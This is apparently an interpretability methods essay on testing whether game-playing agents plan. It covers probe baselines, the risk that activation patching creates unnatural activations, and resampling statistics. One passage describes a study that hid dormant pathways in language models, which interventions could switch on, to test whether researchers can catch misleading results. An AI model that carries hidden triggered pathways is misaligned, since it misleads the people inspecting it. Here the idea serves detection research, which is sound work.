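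*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language, because the ideal model for one simply memorises. Selectivity can also contradict other tests. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that other tests had rated the most selective still reached 74.5% on the random labels.

For planning, a bigger limitation of the control task is that its random labels are unrelated to the board. A probe that works out the next move from the attacked squares would pass easily. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes adding a second control for properties defined by the difference between two sets, such as "chosen" and "rejected". In this control, the researcher builds the strongest possible classifier from the surface differences between the sets. For chess lines, that classifier would use material, checks, captures and exposed kings.

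This is a demanding version of the input-only baseline that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban, and there is no clear point at which to stop strengthening it. The activations of a network without memory depend only on the input, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could match the probe using the input alone. A gap between the probe and the baseline therefore shows that some information is easier to read from the activations than from the input, and the size of the gap depends on how hard the researcher tried to improve the baseline.

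The third kind of baseline is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test with one copy can never give a value below 0.5.

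Random networks may be too weak a baseline, because a trained chess network computes many useful facts about the board that don't involve planning. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, also used networks trained on other equations as baselines. The chess equivalent might be a network trained only to list legal moves. Its training would require it to represent how the pieces move, but not to choose between lines of play. This baseline would require training another network.

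The most direct test would use positions where a strong outside predictor expects one continuation and the agent then plays another. A probe that only infers sensible moves should match the predictor's continuation, while one that reads the agent's plan should match the agent's. In many of these positions the agent will be making a mistake, though, so the test covers an unusual part of its play.

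### Patches from a different context

An intervention such as patching may create a combination of activations that the network never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Copying the second number from (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre.

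Three common intervention methods can produce activations outside the network's natural range. Many of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use and still produce the expected answer.

Edited chess boards are also somewhat unnatural. The version of Leela that Sandmann and colleagues studied receives the seven previous positions along with the current one, but an edited board has no game history. Patching from it therefore combines activations from a real game with activations from a game nobody played.

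In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to test whether researchers could detect misleading interventions. The pathways were inactive on all the normal test prompts, but an intervention could switch them on. Turning the pathways off again showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

An obvious check is whether the patched activations look natural. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at finding the misleading successes, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen did better by limiting each neuron in later layers to its range in natural runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable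 when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only with an optimised method that Liu and Chen had kept away from the directions most likely to be genuine. Ordinary patching in well-studied models is probably safer than these constructed examples suggest, but the check on neuron ranges can miss unusual combinations, and Liu and Chen did not run it on any agent or chess network.

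Intervening at a control location can help rule out general disruption as the cause of an intervention's effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at one token changed the model's stated confidence. Interventions at the next token pushed the activations about as far from normal but had markedly different effects on stated confidence.

In a chess study, the researcher could make two edits of similar size, one that changes the best line and one that doesn't, and patch the same square from each edited board. If both patches remove the right move, they are probably just disrupting the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Pairing the edits this way roughly doubles the number the researcher has to find.

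To test whether a network needs some information, researchers often remove the direction that a probe uses to read it and check whether the network's performance drops. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes how Jiang repeated the probing after such deletions in small sequence models. In every case tested, a new probe recovered the original accuracy because the information was also present in other directions. The size of the performance drop therefore could not show whether the model needed the information.

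Jiang then removed one direction after another until linear probes did no better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3% after removing the same number of random directions. This is a much better test of whether the models use the information, but it covers only what a linear probe can read.

### Counting steps as if they were pairs

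A researcher with 20 level pairs might follow each for ten steps and report 200 comparisons. The margin of error would appear to shrink from 22 points to 7. But if a readout is right at one step of a pair, it will probably be right at the next, where the position is nearly the same. If the correlation between any two steps of a pair is 0.8, the 200 comparisons are worth only

200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 24

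independent ones, and the margin is about 20 points.

Resampling by pair takes this into account. The computer draws 20 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the steps of each pair. It calculates the accuracy, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Ma and Rui used this method with 10,000 resamples for their rhyming couplets, but their five pairs of prompts allow only 126 different resamples, so drawing more can't make up for having so few prompts.

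Mehrafarin and Konstas had 1.77 million activations per layer for Llama, from 9,120 questions. When they split the data into training and test sets, they kept all the activations from each question together, so they never tested a probe on a solution it had trained on. A study of branch pairs should also keep lines from the same game together, as well as rotated copies of the same maze. In Bush and colleagues' steering experiments, this would mean resampling the 25 original designs, not the 200 levels made from them.

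Shuffling the labels of individual steps is a poor test for the same reason. *PhysSAE* found that every smoothly varying property easily passed such a test, because shuffling destroys the smoothness. The researcher should instead swap "chosen" and "rejected" for a whole pair at once. Twenty pairs allow more than a million arrangements, but five allow only 32, so the smallest possible p-value with five pairs is about 3%.

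Steering vectors also need enough pairs to be stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. For most data sets, about 100 pairs were needed to reach a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the 500-pair vector, where 1 means identical directions. A direction from 20 level pairs could change considerably if a different 20 were used.

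### Present, used or compared

These controls support different claims, and passing all the tests for one claim doesn't establish the next.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain information about later steps | A probe works on new pairs, matched or crossed for material and value, and beats the board-only and other-network baselines | The network ignores the information, like a rhyme that a probe can decode but the model doesn't use |
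| The network uses the information | Changing it changes the action as predicted, while placebo patches and random vectors of the same size do not | The network follows only one line, or uses a stored value |
| The network compares alternatives | Changing where one option leads changes that option's score, and the choice switches when it becomes the better one | The scores come from learned patterns rather than from following each route |

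*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, so using both tests supports the second claim more strongly.

The third claim needs a more specific experiment. In the grid, the researcher could keep the left corridor at six steps and change the far end of the right one to make it 14, 10 or 4 steps long. The agent should turn left in the first two mazes and right in the last. If it evaluates both corridors, its activations should also distinguish 14 steps from 10, even though it turns left either way.

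The researcher would then run the 10-step maze again, replacing the activations for the right corridor with those from the 4-step maze. The agent should turn right. Its score for turning right should rise while its score for turning left stays about the same, so the researcher has to report the two scores separately.

A network could pass this test by using a learned estimate of each corridor's length. To check whether it works out the route step by step, the researcher could disturb the activations for a square halfway along the right corridor. If it does, the score for turning right should change only after the activations for the squares between that point and the fork have changed.
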